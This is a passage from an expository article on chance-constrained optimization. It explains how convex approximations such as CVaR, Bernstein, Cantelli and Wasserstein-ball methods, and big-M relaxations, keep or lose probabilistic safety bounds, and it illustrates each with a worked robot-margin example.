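# What happens to probabilistic safety guarantees when constraints are relaxed for scale

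## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says and why it gets approximated

A probabilistic safety guarantee puts an upper bound on the probability that a system will break a specified limit. A power company might promise to keep the chance of falling short of peak demand below a set level, and a robotics team might promise that a drone will hit an obstacle on no more than 1% of its flights. A chance constraint expresses such a guarantee mathematically, and chance-constrained optimization is the search for the best decision that satisfies it. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) lists applications in finance, healthcare, power systems, logistics and wireless communications.

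Engineers seldom enforce a chance constraint exactly, because the probability is usually too hard to compute and the set of decisions that satisfy the constraint is too hard to search. They enforce an easier constraint instead, and whether the original probability guarantee still holds depends on which one they choose.

The idea came from scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds published their model in 1958 in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) describes how the first attempt treated nature as an opponent in a game, but this "clairvoyant malevolence" did not seem to fit the behaviour of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would produce more demand than it could supply,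 and it had already fallen short on several occasions. The team therefore wrote the policy as a rule that holds with a prescribed high probability. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the approach as a general tool for planning under uncertainty. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) dealt with limits that have to hold together, and Prékopa later identified a wide family of probability distributions for which the constraint is mathematically well behaved.

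### The chance constraint

The usual way to write it is

P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the decision, ξ is whatever is random, and f measures how far the outcome is past the limit, so f is positive when the system breaks the limit and zero or negative otherwise. P is probability over ξ. The tolerated violation, ε, is the largest acceptable probability of breaking the limit. The violation probability of x is P(f(x, ξ) > 0), and x is acceptable when this is at most ε. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision makers. Engineering can require far smaller values, and Nemirovski (2012) mentions 10⁻⁵ and below in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*.

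A robot drives along the edge of a zone it must not enter. Its planner keeps the path a distance m from the edge, but the robot's true position differs from the plan by a random error ξ, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ and is positive towards the zone. The decision x is the margin m, and f(m, ξ) = ξ − m. If the error is normally distributed and ε is 1%, the constraint holds exactly when m ≥ 2.33σ, because a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. With σ = 10 cm, the margin must be at least 23.3 cm.

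Nothing has been approximated so far, and the same method works for somewhat larger problems. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) shows that a single linear limit with normally distributed coefficients becomes a deterministic condition that standard solvers handle efficiently, provided ε is at most one half. That condition also contains the factor 2.33, multiplied by a standard deviation that depends on the decision.

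The 1% figure depends on the assumed distribution. If the true standard deviation is 12 cm and the engineer believed it was 10, the robot enters the zone 2.6% of the time with the 23.3 cm margin. One response is to use an ambiguous chance constraint, which has to hold for every distribution in some plausible set but is harder to solve.

### Four statements about safety

Suppose the robot takes 100 steps along the edge, with a new error at each step. People call such a run "safe" in at least four senses.

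| Statement | Condition | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm is small | E[harm] ≤ d | The mean depth of intrusion stays below d |
| Each limit holds with high probability | P(fᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, for each i separately | At any given step the robot is outside the zone with probability 99% |
| All limits hold together with high probability | P(fᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every i) ≥ 1 − ε | A whole run passes without an intrusion with probability 99% |
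| The limits always hold | P(fᵢ(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every i) = 1 | No run includes an intrusion |

The average intrusion can be small even when violations are frequent. With σ = 10 cm and a margin of 10 cm, the mean intrusion per step is about 8 mm, but the robot is inside the zone at 16% of its steps. The average is low because most intrusions are shallow and steps outside the zone count as zero.

Individual chance constraints bound the risk at each step, while a joint chance constraint bounds the risk of the whole run. The difference is easy to overlook and can be large. A margin of 2.33σ gives the robot a 99% chance of staying out of the zone at each step. If the errors are independent, its chance of staying out for all 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it enters the zone at some point in 63% of its runs.

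Individual constraints can still enforce a joint one if they are strict enough. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing a 0.01% chance of violation at each of the 100 steps therefore keeps the chance for the whole run within 1%, and the margin grows to 3.72σ. That margin is almost exactly right if the errors are independent. If one miscalibrated sensor causes the same error throughout the run, 2.33σ is enough, and the 3.72σ margin is 60% wider than necessary. Geng and Xie note that a good division of ε among the limits is usually hard to find.

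No finite margin can guarantee that the constraints always hold, because a normally distributed error has no largest value. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes chance constraints as a compromise with that requirement, which may be too costly or impossible to meet. However, a joint chance constraint at 1% does not limit how severe the violations can be in the remaining 1% of runs. Other risk measures partly address this, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst ε share of outcomes.

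### Violation and confidence

In practice the engineer doesn't know σ or the shape of the distribution, and sets the margin from a log of past errors. This adds a second source of risk, because the log is also random and may happen to contain only mild errors.

A guarantee based on data therefore involves two probabilities. It states that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the resulting decision has a violation probability of at most ε. The confidence failure β is the probability of drawing data for which the bound ε does not hold. Suppose the engineer sets the margin equal to the largest of 100 recorded errors. The true violation probability exceeds 1% exactly when all 100 errors fall in the lower 99% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰. For a claimed bound of 1%, β is therefore about 37%. More data would lower β.

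ε concerns the robot's next run, while β concerns the data set already collected, so repeated runs with the same margin don't average β out. Before any data are collected, the probability that the next run breaks the limit is at most the sum of the two, ε + β. A claim based on data is incomplete if it gives ε without β.

The amount of data also sets a limit that more computation cannot remove. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, point out that N observations cannot identify a decision with a violation probability below 1/N without assumptions about the distribution.

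### Decisions made in sequence

The margin m is a single number that the engineer fixes in advance, but most robots and learning systems choose a new action at every step. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, such as the robot's position and speed. The controller picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. One run under a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A constrained MDP adds a cost at each step, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit d. In the notation above, x is now the policy, and ξ covers everything random that happens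 during the run.

The limit in a constrained MDP is thus a limit on an average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states that this is not equivalent to a chance constraint on the trajectory. An example in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much the two can differ. At each step, an agent either goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right and stops. If total damage may never exceed five, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly five units. If only the expected damage may not exceed five, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The average is again five, but a sixth of the runs end with no damage and about 13% end with more than ten units.

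Constraints on averages are still the most common in the field. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to state a safety constraint, and its table of representative work has more than twenty entries for expected total cost and four for the joint chance constraint. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing learning algorithms can handle it with little change. The joint constraint is hard to work with directly, and most of the work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

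### Why exact treatment fails at scale

Computing the violation probability means integrating a probability density over the region where the system breaks a limit, with one dimension for each random quantity. With one normally distributed error, the answer can be looked up in a table. The problem is already hard for a single linear limit when the errors are spread uniformly over a box. For that case, Nemirovski cites a result of Khachiyan that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability to high accuracy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of digits wanted. Normal errors are also hard to handle when several limits must hold together. *Chance-Constrained Controller State and Reference Governor* (2020) treats a control problem where the exact constraint requires integrating a multivariate normal density over a polyhedron, and it uses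 approximations instead.

Simulation is the general alternative, and for moderate ε it can check a single decision well enough. Small ε requires many more runs. At a violation probability of 10⁻⁵, ten million simulated runs produce about 100 violations, enough to estimate the probability to within roughly 10%. An optimizer would have to repeat that check for each of the many candidates it considers.

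Searching among the candidates is also difficult because the acceptable decisions often form a non-convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and fast optimization methods depend on this property. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give an example with two decision variables, two linear limits and nine possible outcomes, where both limits must hold together with probability at least 60%. Their table of outcomes implies that the decision (0.55, 0.35) succeeds with probability 66% and (0.5, 0.5) with probability 70%. The point halfway between them succeeds with probability only 46%, so a method that moves in a straight line from one safe decision to the other passes through unsafe ones.

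Some problems lack one of these obstacles. For example, Prékopa's distributions give convex sets for certain constraints, though the probability may still be hard to compute. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination of a computable probability and a convex set a "rare commodity", and Deo and Murthy still describe it as rare two decades later. In general, the problem is strongly NP-hard. Geng and Xie also report a result by Ahmed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a constant factor of the best objective value.

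These difficulties grow with the size of the problem. Replacing the distribution with a list of samples makes the probability easy to compute by counting, but the solver must then choose which samples may violate the constraint. With 1,000 samples and ε = 5%, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 50 exceptions. The drone in the experiments of Mestres and colleagues receives 100 commands a second in ten-second episodes, so it could hit something at any of 1,000 steps. Dividing a 1% allowance equally among those steps leaves 0.001% for each, which would raise the margin in the robot example to 4.26σ. When a robot learns from experience, the formula for the transition probabilities is also unknown.

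### Inner approximations and outer relaxations

Most of the substitutes that engineers use fall into one of two groups, depending on whether every decision that satisfies the easier constraint also satisfies the original.

A substitute constraint that admits only safe solutions is an inner approximation. Geng and Xie call this a "safe approximation", and Nemirovski and Shapiro call it "conservative". For example, requiring m ≥ 3σ instead of m ≥ 2.33σ keeps the violation probability at or below 0.14%, well within the 1% bound, but makes the detour wider. The danger is to performance. In a corridor with room for a margin of only 2.5σ, the substitute problem has no solution, although the original does.

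An outer relaxation, such as requiring m ≥ 2σ, admits every decision that satisfies the original constraint and some that don't. It allows the correct margin of 2.33σ, but an optimizer minimizing path length will choose 2σ, where the violation probability is 2.3%, more than twice the tolerance. The relaxation is still useful for ruling out plans, because any plan with a margin below 2σ also violates the original constraint. *Convex relaxations of chance constrained optimization problems* (2011) builds such relaxations to obtain a lower bound on the minimum objective value.

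Papers use the word "relaxation" for both kinds of approximation. *Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) calls CVaR a "convex relaxation" in a paragraph about inner approximations. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the word for a condition that averages the probability of being safe over the time steps, which is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, a robot that enters the forbidden zone at exactly one of its 100 steps in every run has an average safety probability of 99% over the steps, even though every run is unsafe.

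Chance determines whether some substitutes are inner or outer. A margin equal to the largest recorded error gives an inner approximation if that error was at least 2.33σ and an outer relaxation if it was smaller. The engineer does not know σ, so she cannot tell which one she has. The probability of the bad case, an outer relaxation, is β.

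## Stricter convex substitutes that keep the bound

The 3σ margin that keeps the robot's violation probability below 1% came from a table of the normal distribution. Most problems have many random quantities and no such table. Nemirovski and Shapiro give a general way to construct inner approximations for these problems. The engineer replaces the violation probability with a larger quantity that is easier to compute and optimize. If that quantity is at most ε, so is the violation probability.

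### Bounding a probability by an average

Write Z for f(x, ξ), which is positive when the system breaks the limit. Give each outcome a score of 1 if Z > 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of this score, called the indicator, is the violation probability. Any function ψ that lies on or above the indicator everywhere has an average at least as large, so

P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z)].

Dividing Z by a positive number t does not change its sign, so the bound P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z/t)] holds for every t > 0. The engineer may use whichever t makes the right-hand side smallest.

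The indicator itself is a poor target for an optimizer because it is flat everywhere except for one jump. Nemirovski and Shapiro choose ψ to be convex, non-negative and non-decreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and larger values for positive z. They call such a ψ a generating function. Requiring the bound to be at most ε and multiplying through by t gives the substitute constraint

t E[ψ(Z/t)] − tε ≤ 0 for some t > 0.

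If f is convex in the decision x, the left side is jointly convex in x and t, so a solver can optimize both at once. An earlier proposal by Pintér used the exponential function in the same way but fixed the scale in advance.

### CVaR, and the sense in which it is tightest

The simplest generating function is a ramp, ψ(z) = max(0, 1 + z). It is zero up to z = −1, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising beyond it. The constraint becomes E[max(0, Z + t)] ≤ tε, which is the same as requiring CVaR to be at most zero, where

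CVaR(Z) = minimum over τ of { τ + E[max(0, Z − τ)] / ε }.

For a continuous distribution, the minimizing τ is the level that Z exceeds with probability ε. This level is known in finance as the value at risk (VaR), and the original chance constraint is equivalent to requiring VaR to be at most zero. CVaR is the average of Z over the outcomes beyond that level, so it is never smaller than VaR, and requiring CVaR to be at most zero is stricter.

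For the robot with normal errors and ε = 1%, the worst 1% of errors begin at 2.33σ and average 2.67σ, so the CVaR margin is 2.67σ, or 26.7 cm when σ is 10 cm. The ramp starts at an error of 2.33σ and reaches 1 at the edge of the zone. With this margin, the robot enters the zone 0.38% of the time, well under the 1% allowed.

CVaR is often called the tightest convex approximation, and the proof is short. A convex function lies above its tangent, so a generating function with slope a at zero is at least 1 + az. Since it is also non-negative, it is at least max(0, 1 + az). This is the ramp with a different slope, which the free scale t absorbs, so no other generating function can give a smaller bound.

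This comparison covers only bounds that average a convex score of a single limit, so it does not show that CVaR is the best convex constraint on the decision. In the robot example, the exact condition, m ≥ 2.33σ, is already convex, yet CVaR requires m ≥ 2.67σ. Nemirovski and Shapiro also point out that there is no best generating function when several limits must hold together.

CVaR loses performance because the ramp keeps rising past the limit, so an outcome that breaks the limit by a wide margin counts as much more than one violation. *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) studies a remedy for problems with a finite list of possible outcomes, which is to give each outcome its own positive scale. Shrinking the scale of the outcomes that are allowed to break the limit can make each count as little more than one violation, while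 enlarging the scale of the others can make them count as zero. For convex problems that meet a mild feasibility condition, the best scales recover the exact optimum. However, finding them amounts to choosing which outcomes may break the limit, which makes the problem NP-hard again.

### The Bernstein bound

Computing CVaR requires averaging a ramp function over the joint distribution of all the random quantities. Nemirovski notes that this average rarely has a closed form, and that simulation becomes impractical when ε is very small. An exponential generating function, ψ(z) = eᶻ, gives a looser bound that is often far easier to compute.

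In the robot example, E[exp((ξ − m)/t)] equals exp(−m/t + σ²/2t²). This is smallest at t = σ²/m, where it bounds the violation probability by exp(−m²/2σ²). Setting that bound equal to ε gives m = σ√(2 ln(1/ε)), which is 3.03σ for ε = 1%. The actual violation probability with that margin is 0.12%.

This is the Bernstein approximation. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (Cao and Zavala, 2020) shows that it is equivalent to requiring the entropic value at risk (EVaR) to be at most zero. Because VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR always holds, the Bernstein margin is never smaller than the CVaR margin.

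If the random quantities are independent and enter the constraint linearly, a high-dimensional integral splits into one-dimensional ones, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. The size of the problem does not depend on ε, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ takes no more computation than one of 5%.

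The method can also work when the full distributions are unknown. Suppose the robot's position error is the sum of 100 independent errors, each between −1 cm and 1 cm. If the engineer knows only these ranges, the Bernstein approximation gives the worst-case margin of 100 cm. If she also knows that each error averages zero, a formula in Nemirovski and Shapiro gives a margin of 3.03 × √100 cm, or 30.3 cm, for any distributions that meet these conditions.

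This result requires the errors to be independent. If one fault sets all 100 errors to +1 cm or all to −1 cm, with equal probability, each error still averages zero and stays in its range. But half of the time the total is 100 cm towards the zone, and the 30.3 cm margin fails. Nemirovski calls the independence assumption the bottleneck of the method.

Nemirovski also shows that, under mild conditions, a convex inner approximation of a linear chance constraint is equivalent to requiring the constraint to hold for every point in some convex set of errors. In the 100-error example, the set is a ball of radius 3.03 cm in 100 dimensions. The 1% bound can hold even if the ball contains none of the possible outcomes. For example, if each error is independently +1 cm or −1 cm, every outcome is 10 cm from the centre. An engineer who checked whether the ball contained 99% of the data would therefore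 reject a valid guarantee.

Nemirovski describes a compromise between the two bounds for cases where the distributions are known. It uses generating functions built from several exponentials, which follow the CVaR ramp closely over a wide interval and are still easy to average.

### When only the mean and variance are known

Squaring the ramp gives another generating function, max(0, 1 + z)². Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025), in *Event Constrained Programming*, list it as the Chebyshev approximation, and Swain and Ojha (2023), in *Robust Portfolio Optimization under Ambiguous Chance Constraints*, include a piecewise quadratic function among their generating functions for investment problems in which the distributions are uncertain. Dropping the maximum only raises the score, so

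P(Z > 0) ≤ E[(1 + Z/t)²],

and the right side depends only on the mean and variance of Z. For the robot, Z has mean −m and variance σ², so the bound is ((t − m)² + σ²)/t². It is smallest at t = m + σ²/m, where it equals

σ² / (σ² + m²).

Setting the bound in Cantelli's inequality to ε gives m = σ√((1 − ε)/ε), which is 9.95σ when ε is 1%, or almost a metre when σ is 10 cm. Some reinforcement learning methods also rely on this inequality to train policies.

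The margin is much larger than 2.33σ, but it cannot be reduced without more information about the distribution, because for any margin, some distribution with the given mean and variance reaches Cantelli's bound.

| Method | What the engineer must know | Margin at ε = 1% | Violation probability at that margin, normal errors | Margin at ε = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Errors are normal; σ | 2.33σ | 1% | 4.26σ |
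| CVaR | The distribution (here normal) | 2.67σ | 0.38% | 4.48σ |
| Bernstein | Averages of exponentials of the error (here normal) | 3.03σ | 0.12% | 4.80σ |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance | 9.95σ | About 10⁻²³ | 316σ |

### What happens if the errors are not normal

Suppose the engineer has the right mean and standard deviation, assumes normal errors and sets the margin to 2.33σ. By Cantelli's inequality, the true violation probability can be as high as 1/(1 + 2.33²), or 15.6%.

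For example, a working position sensor might have only two possible errors. In 84.4% of cases, the robot is 4.3 cm further from the zone than planned, and in the other 15.6%, it is just over 23.3 cm closer and enters the zone. The mean error is zero and the standard deviation is 10 cm, as the engineer believed, so the solver still reports a feasible solution.

The CVaR and Bernstein margins in the table also assume normal errors. Without that assumption, their violation probabilities can reach 12.3% and 9.8%, respectively. Both methods still keep the bound for the distribution the engineer specified, which is the most any inner approximation can guarantee.

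A two-valued error is an extreme case. For less extreme errors, the harm from wrongly assuming a normal distribution can depend heavily on the tolerance. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common model of errors with occasional large outliers. If the errors follow it and have the same standard deviation, the 2.33σ margin fails 1.4% of the time, modestly above the 1% tolerance. At ε = 0.001%, the normal margin of 4.26σ fails 0.26% of the time, about 250 times the tolerance.

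The assumption is easy to overlook because it may appear only as a number in the formula. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the same form of constraint, the mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation, for several distributional assumptions and changes only the multiplier.

### Splitting a joint constraint

These methods apply directly to a single limit. For several limits, the usual first step is to divide ε among them using Boole's inequality and apply one of the bounds above to each. Ideally the solver would also choose the division, but Nemirovski and Shapiro note that this destroys convexity. The simplest choice is to divide ε equally.

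An example from power grids shows how the division can go wrong. Electricity can flow along a transmission line in either direction, and the line has a capacity both ways. *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (Lubin, Bienstock and Vielma, 2016) describes an earlier model that splits this requirement into two one-sided constraints, each at the full tolerance ε. Boole's inequality then guarantees only 2ε. If the flow is normally distributed around zero, the violation probability can equal 2ε, because the flow cannot exceed both capacities at once and so the two risks add up. Using ε/2 on each side restores the bound. With ε at 1%, this raises the required capacity from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations of the flow. The paper also proves that the two-sided constraint is convex without the split when errors are normal and ε is at most one half.

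Boole's inequality is exact for mutually exclusive events and loosest for events that happen together. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) reports that the inequality is loose in its benchmarks, where the same noise affects every constraint.

The alternative is to combine the limits by constraining the CVaR of the largest fᵢ in each outcome. Neither approach is always better. An equal split gave the robot a margin of 3.72σ for its 100-step run. Constraining the CVaR of the largest error requires a margin of only 2.67σ if one error persists throughout the run, but about 3.96σ if the errors are independent.

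### Smooth scores that are not convex

Many engineers replace the indicator with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, because gradient-based solvers handle it well. They usually use s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−τz)), where τ sets the steepness. The curve is centred on the limit, so s(0) = 1/2 and every violation gets a value between 1/2 and 1, which puts the curve below the indicator exactly where the system is unsafe.

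An average score of 5% guarantees a violation probability of at most 10%, not 5%, because each violation scores at least one half. Violations can be that frequent, since the average score is about 5% when 10% of outcomes barely break the limit and the rest are far inside it. Optimization can favor such solutions because a slight violation scores only about half as much as a severe one. A steeper curve does not remove the factor of two.

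Doubling the score does remove it, because 2s(z) is at least 1 for every violation. Shifting the curve towards the safe side also helps. If the shift raises the score at the limit to 0.99, an average of 5% guarantees at most 5.05%, and dividing the score by 0.99 recovers 5% exactly. Cao and Zavala start from the curve

(1 + μ) / (μ + e^(−τz)),

which is both shifted and scaled. It equals 1 at the limit for every positive μ and τ, so it lies on or above the indicator. With μ = 1 it is simply the doubled sigmoid. Their own version, SigVaR, doubles this curve, subtracts 1 and replaces negative values with zero, so that outcomes well inside the limit cost nothing. The same idea of a score that lies above the indicator has reached constraints on language models.

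A score that levels off can approximate the indicator much more closely than CVaR does. Making the CVaR ramp 1 cm wide and capping it at 1 reduces the robot's required margin from 26.7 cm to 23.8 cm, close to the exact 23.3 cm. Cao and Zavala prove that SigVaR also approaches the original constraint as its parameters grow.

The resulting problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. That solution may perform worse than the global optimum, but it is still safe because every decision that satisfies the constraint is safe. Steep curves also cause numerical trouble, so Cao and Zavala first solve the CVaR problem, use its solution as a feasible starting point and then tighten the curve in stages.

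### Guarding against a wrong distribution

Cantelli's margin enforces an ambiguous chance constraint, also called a distributionally robust one. Its ambiguity set (the distributions considered plausible) contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. More data improve the estimates of the mean and variance, but the set never shrinks to the true distribution. Even with a million recorded errors, Cantelli's margin is still 9.95σ. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, give the set's failure to shrink as a reason to build it around the data instead.

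Some ambiguity sets can be handled just by using a smaller ε. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that if the true probability density is nowhere more than twice the assumed one, enforcing ε/2 under the assumed distribution is enough. For the robot, this raises the margin from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. The result does not cover the case where the true standard deviation is 12 cm instead of 10, because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit as the error increases.

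A Wasserstein ball allows for errors that do not appear in the data. It contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of the one that gives each of the N records probability 1/N. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

The worst distribution in the ball is formed by moving records just into the unsafe region, nearest first, until the moves use up the allowance θ. The robust constraint therefore holds when moving an ε share of the records into the unsafe region would use at least θ.

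With 1,000 recorded errors and ε = 1%, this share is the ten largest errors. If the margin is larger than all ten, it has to exceed their average by θ/ε. A radius θ of 1 mm adds 10 cm. At ε = 0.001%, θ/ε would be 100 m.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, compare this constraint with its CVaR version. The two differ only in how they treat records that are already unsafe. The exact constraint counts their distance to the unsafe region as zero, while CVaR counts it as negative, so the other records must be farther from that region to compensate. When the robot's ten largest errors are all inside the margin, the two constraints agree. In larger problems, where the best decision may leave a few records unsafe, Chen and colleagues show that CVaR, Boole's inequality and a third method, ALSO-X, can each give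 arbitrarily poor solutions. They also show that none of the three is always better than the others. The exact version needs integer variables and soon requires too much computation for large problems.

#### The radius that theory requires

The safety proof relies on the ball containing the true distribution. If it does with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, then with the same confidence, every decision that satisfies the robust constraint has a violation probability of at most ε. For distributions without heavy tails, standard results give a sufficient radius that shrinks like 1/√N for one random quantity and like N^(−1/K) for K quantities when K is more than two. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. The formulas also contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution.

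The margin is large even in one dimension. With 1,000 normally distributed errors and σ = 10 cm, the recorded distribution is on average about 4 mm from the true one. A radius of 4 mm adds 40 cm to the margin, bringing it to about 67 cm. Containing the true distribution with high confidence requires a larger radius.

Engineers therefore often choose the radius by cross-validation. They hold out part of the data, compute decisions for several radii from the rest, and keep a small radius whose decisions do well on the held-out data. The chosen decision may well be safe, since containing the true distribution is sufficient for safety but not necessary. But the proof no longer applies, because nothing ensures that the smaller ball contains the true distribution. Chen and colleagues state this condition when they say that Wasserstein balls are confidence regions "if properly calibrated".

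The remaining evidence comes from the validation data, and it is weak at small ε. Suppose the engineer sets aside 200 errors and accepts a radius if at most two of them break the limit. A decision with a violation probability of 2%, twice the tolerance, passes this test 24% of the time, and trying several radii gives unsafe decisions more chances to pass. Testing the final decision on data not used to choose it would give a valid β again, but the guarantee would come from the test, not the Wasserstein ball.

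### How the cost grows as ε shrinks

Deo and Murthy study how the cost of the best decision grows as ε approaches zero. Under fairly general conditions, it grows in proportion to a fixed power of the level that the heaviest-tailed random component exceeds with probability ε. They then check which approximations preserve this growth rate.

For light-tailed distributions such as the normal, the relative loss from CVaR and from Boole's inequality disappears as ε approaches zero. The table above shows this trend for CVaR, whose margin is 15% larger than the exact one at ε = 1% and 5% larger at 0.001%. Over the same range, the Bernstein margin goes from 30% larger than the exact one to 13% larger.

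For heavy-tailed distributions, both methods require margins that are larger than the exact margin by a constant factor. If the probability of an error larger than s falls like 1/s³, the CVaR margin approaches 1.5 times the exact margin. If it falls like 1/s², the factor is 2. Deo and Murthy find that the CVaR decision is still proportional to the best one in the limit, so a line search that scales the decision back until its violation probability reaches ε brings it close to the optimum.

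The common ambiguity sets, which are based on moments, Wasserstein distance or Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another), change the growth rate itself and lead to exponentially higher costs. For example, Cantelli's margin is about four times the exact normal margin at ε = 1% and 74 times at 0.001%. Sets that fix the distribution of each random component and leave open only how the components depend on each other raise the cost by at most a constant factor. Some carefully chosen divergences do the same, up to a logarithmic factor. For very small ε, an engineer therefore gains more from studying the tail of each component than from modelling the dependence between components, though a wrong model of dependence can still break the bound.

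The tail of the error distribution also determines how much a larger margin reduces the violation probability. With normal errors, doubling the robot's margin from 2.33σ to 4.65σ reduces it from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. With a tail that falls like 1/s³, doubling a large margin reduces it only by a factor of eight.

### Are these methods too cautious?

Ovalle and colleagues describe the convex approximations as typically quite conservative in practice, and Nemirovski and Shapiro's own experiment supports this. They divided one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets to maximize the profit that the portfolio would reach with at least 95% probability. The Bernstein solution guaranteed a profit of 5.86 cents at that probability, but in 10,000 simulations it fell short only 0.2% of the time, compared with the 5% allowed.

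The Bernstein problem can be made less conservative by solving it with a tolerance above 5%. The engineer estimates the solution's true violation probability by simulation and keeps raising the tolerance as long as that probability stays within 5%. The best setting was 30%, which gave a portfolio with a promised profit of 6.89 cents. It fell short of that profit 4.3% of the time, and the simulations showed with 99.9% confidence that its violation probability was at most 5.0%. If the portfolio were never allowed to fall short, the promised profit would be zero. A separate calculation showed, also with 99.9% confidence, that no portfolio within the 5% limit could have a promised profit above 7.99 cents. Tuning raised the promised profit from 73% of that ceiling to 86%.

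After tuning, a Bernstein constraint set at 30% guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 30%, so the 5% bound comes entirely from the simulations. That bound has a β of 0.1%, which the untuned solution does not need. An engineer who tests ten tolerances should either use a tenth of β for each test or test the final choice on new simulations.

Simulation can support such a test only if ε is not too small. At a tolerance of 0.1%, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that more than 100,000 simulations are needed to confirm, with 99.99% confidence, a solution whose true violation probability is 10% below the tolerance. The untuned Bernstein method needs no test and is no harder to solve at that tolerance. In the same experiment, it still gave a promised profit of 4.45 cents. According to Deo and Murthy's results, light-tailed problems also lose the least from CVaR and Boole's inequality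 when tolerances are very small. Heavy-tailed problems keep their constant-factor loss, and at such tolerances the checks needed to scale a decision back also require a lot of computation.

Both the proof and the simulations take the distribution of returns as given. If real returns have heavier tails than the model, the tuned portfolio has almost no room for error, while the untuned portfolio has some because it fell short 25 times less often than allowed.

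## Convex relaxations that enlarge the feasible set

An engineer can also make a chance constraint easier by loosening it. The usual starting point is an exact formulation. If a list of N sampled outcomes stands in for the distribution, the violation probability is a count, and the solver can do the counting. It gives each outcome ξₖ a marker bₖ, which equals 1 if the outcome may break the limit and 0 if it may not:

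f(x, ξₖ) ≤ M bₖ for every k, with each bₖ either 0 or 1, and b₁ + … + b_N ≤ εN.

The big-M formulation is named for the constant M, which is large enough that the first condition has no effect when bₖ = 1. The formulation also covers joint constraints, because limits that must hold together can share one marker per outcome. Ovalle and colleagues note that linear limits stay linear in this formulation, but the binary markers make large problems hard to solve, especially when the limits are nonlinear.

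### Fractional markers

The standard relaxation lets each marker take any value between 0 and 1. If f is convex in the decision, the problem becomes convex, and the solver no longer has to search through combinations of exceptions.

With 100 outcomes, ε = 5% and M = 20, the exact problem allows at most five markers to equal 1. The relaxed problem allows the solver to set every marker to 0.05. The markers still add up to 5, so the count is satisfied, but each outcome only has to meet f ≤ 1. All 100 outcomes can therefore break the limit by one unit while the solver still reports a feasible solution.

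The smallest marker that an outcome needs is its violation divided by M. Substituting this into the count shows what the relaxation really enforces:

average of max(0, f(x, ξₖ)) ≤ εM.

This limits the average size of a violation, which is the weakest of the four safety statements at the start. The relaxation also caps each violation at M, because no marker can exceed 1, but the cap has no effect when M is large. Both limits depend on the constant M, which has no physical meaning.

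Suppose the robot's log holds 100 errors that are close to normally distributed with σ = 10 cm, the largest being 25 cm. At ε = 5%, the exact margin is 16.4 cm. With M = 20 cm, the relaxation allows an average intrusion of 1 cm, so a margin of 9.0 cm is enough, and about 18 of the 100 errors exceed it. With M = 200 cm, a margin of zero satisfies the relaxation, and half of the errors take the robot into the zone. The relaxation also caps each violation at M, which matters when M is small. With M = 12 cm, the cap raises the margin to 13 cm, and about ten errors exceed it. The smallest M that admits the exact solution is 8.6 cm, because the largest error exceeds the exact margin by that much. The cap then raises the margin to 16.4 cm, so the relaxed solution is the exact one and the 5% bound holds. But the engineer can only calculate this M if she already knows the exact margin. Otherwise she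 should make M as small as she can justify and not rely on the relaxation for the bound.

### What a relaxed solution is good for

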